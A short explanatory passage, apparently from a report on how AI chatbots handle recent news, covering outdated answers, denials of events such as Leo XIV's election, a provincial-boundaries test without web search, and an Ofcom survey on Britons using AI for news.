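Current products still give outdated answers, but it is less clear how often they deny that recent events happened. The clearest examples of denial, about Leo XIV and Maduro, are from October 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since replaced the models involved. Full Fact's question set is small and mostly about British public life, so it can't establish a general rate for either error.

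The underlying models still need search. In Phan and Nguyen's test, even GPT-6 mostly gave abolished provinces when the date was only in the system prompt. The models couldn't search the web in that test, and searching would probably have corrected many of the answers. More people are relying on these products for news. By September 2026, one in five Britons used AI to access it, according to an Ofcom survey reported by Ponsford (2026) in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.
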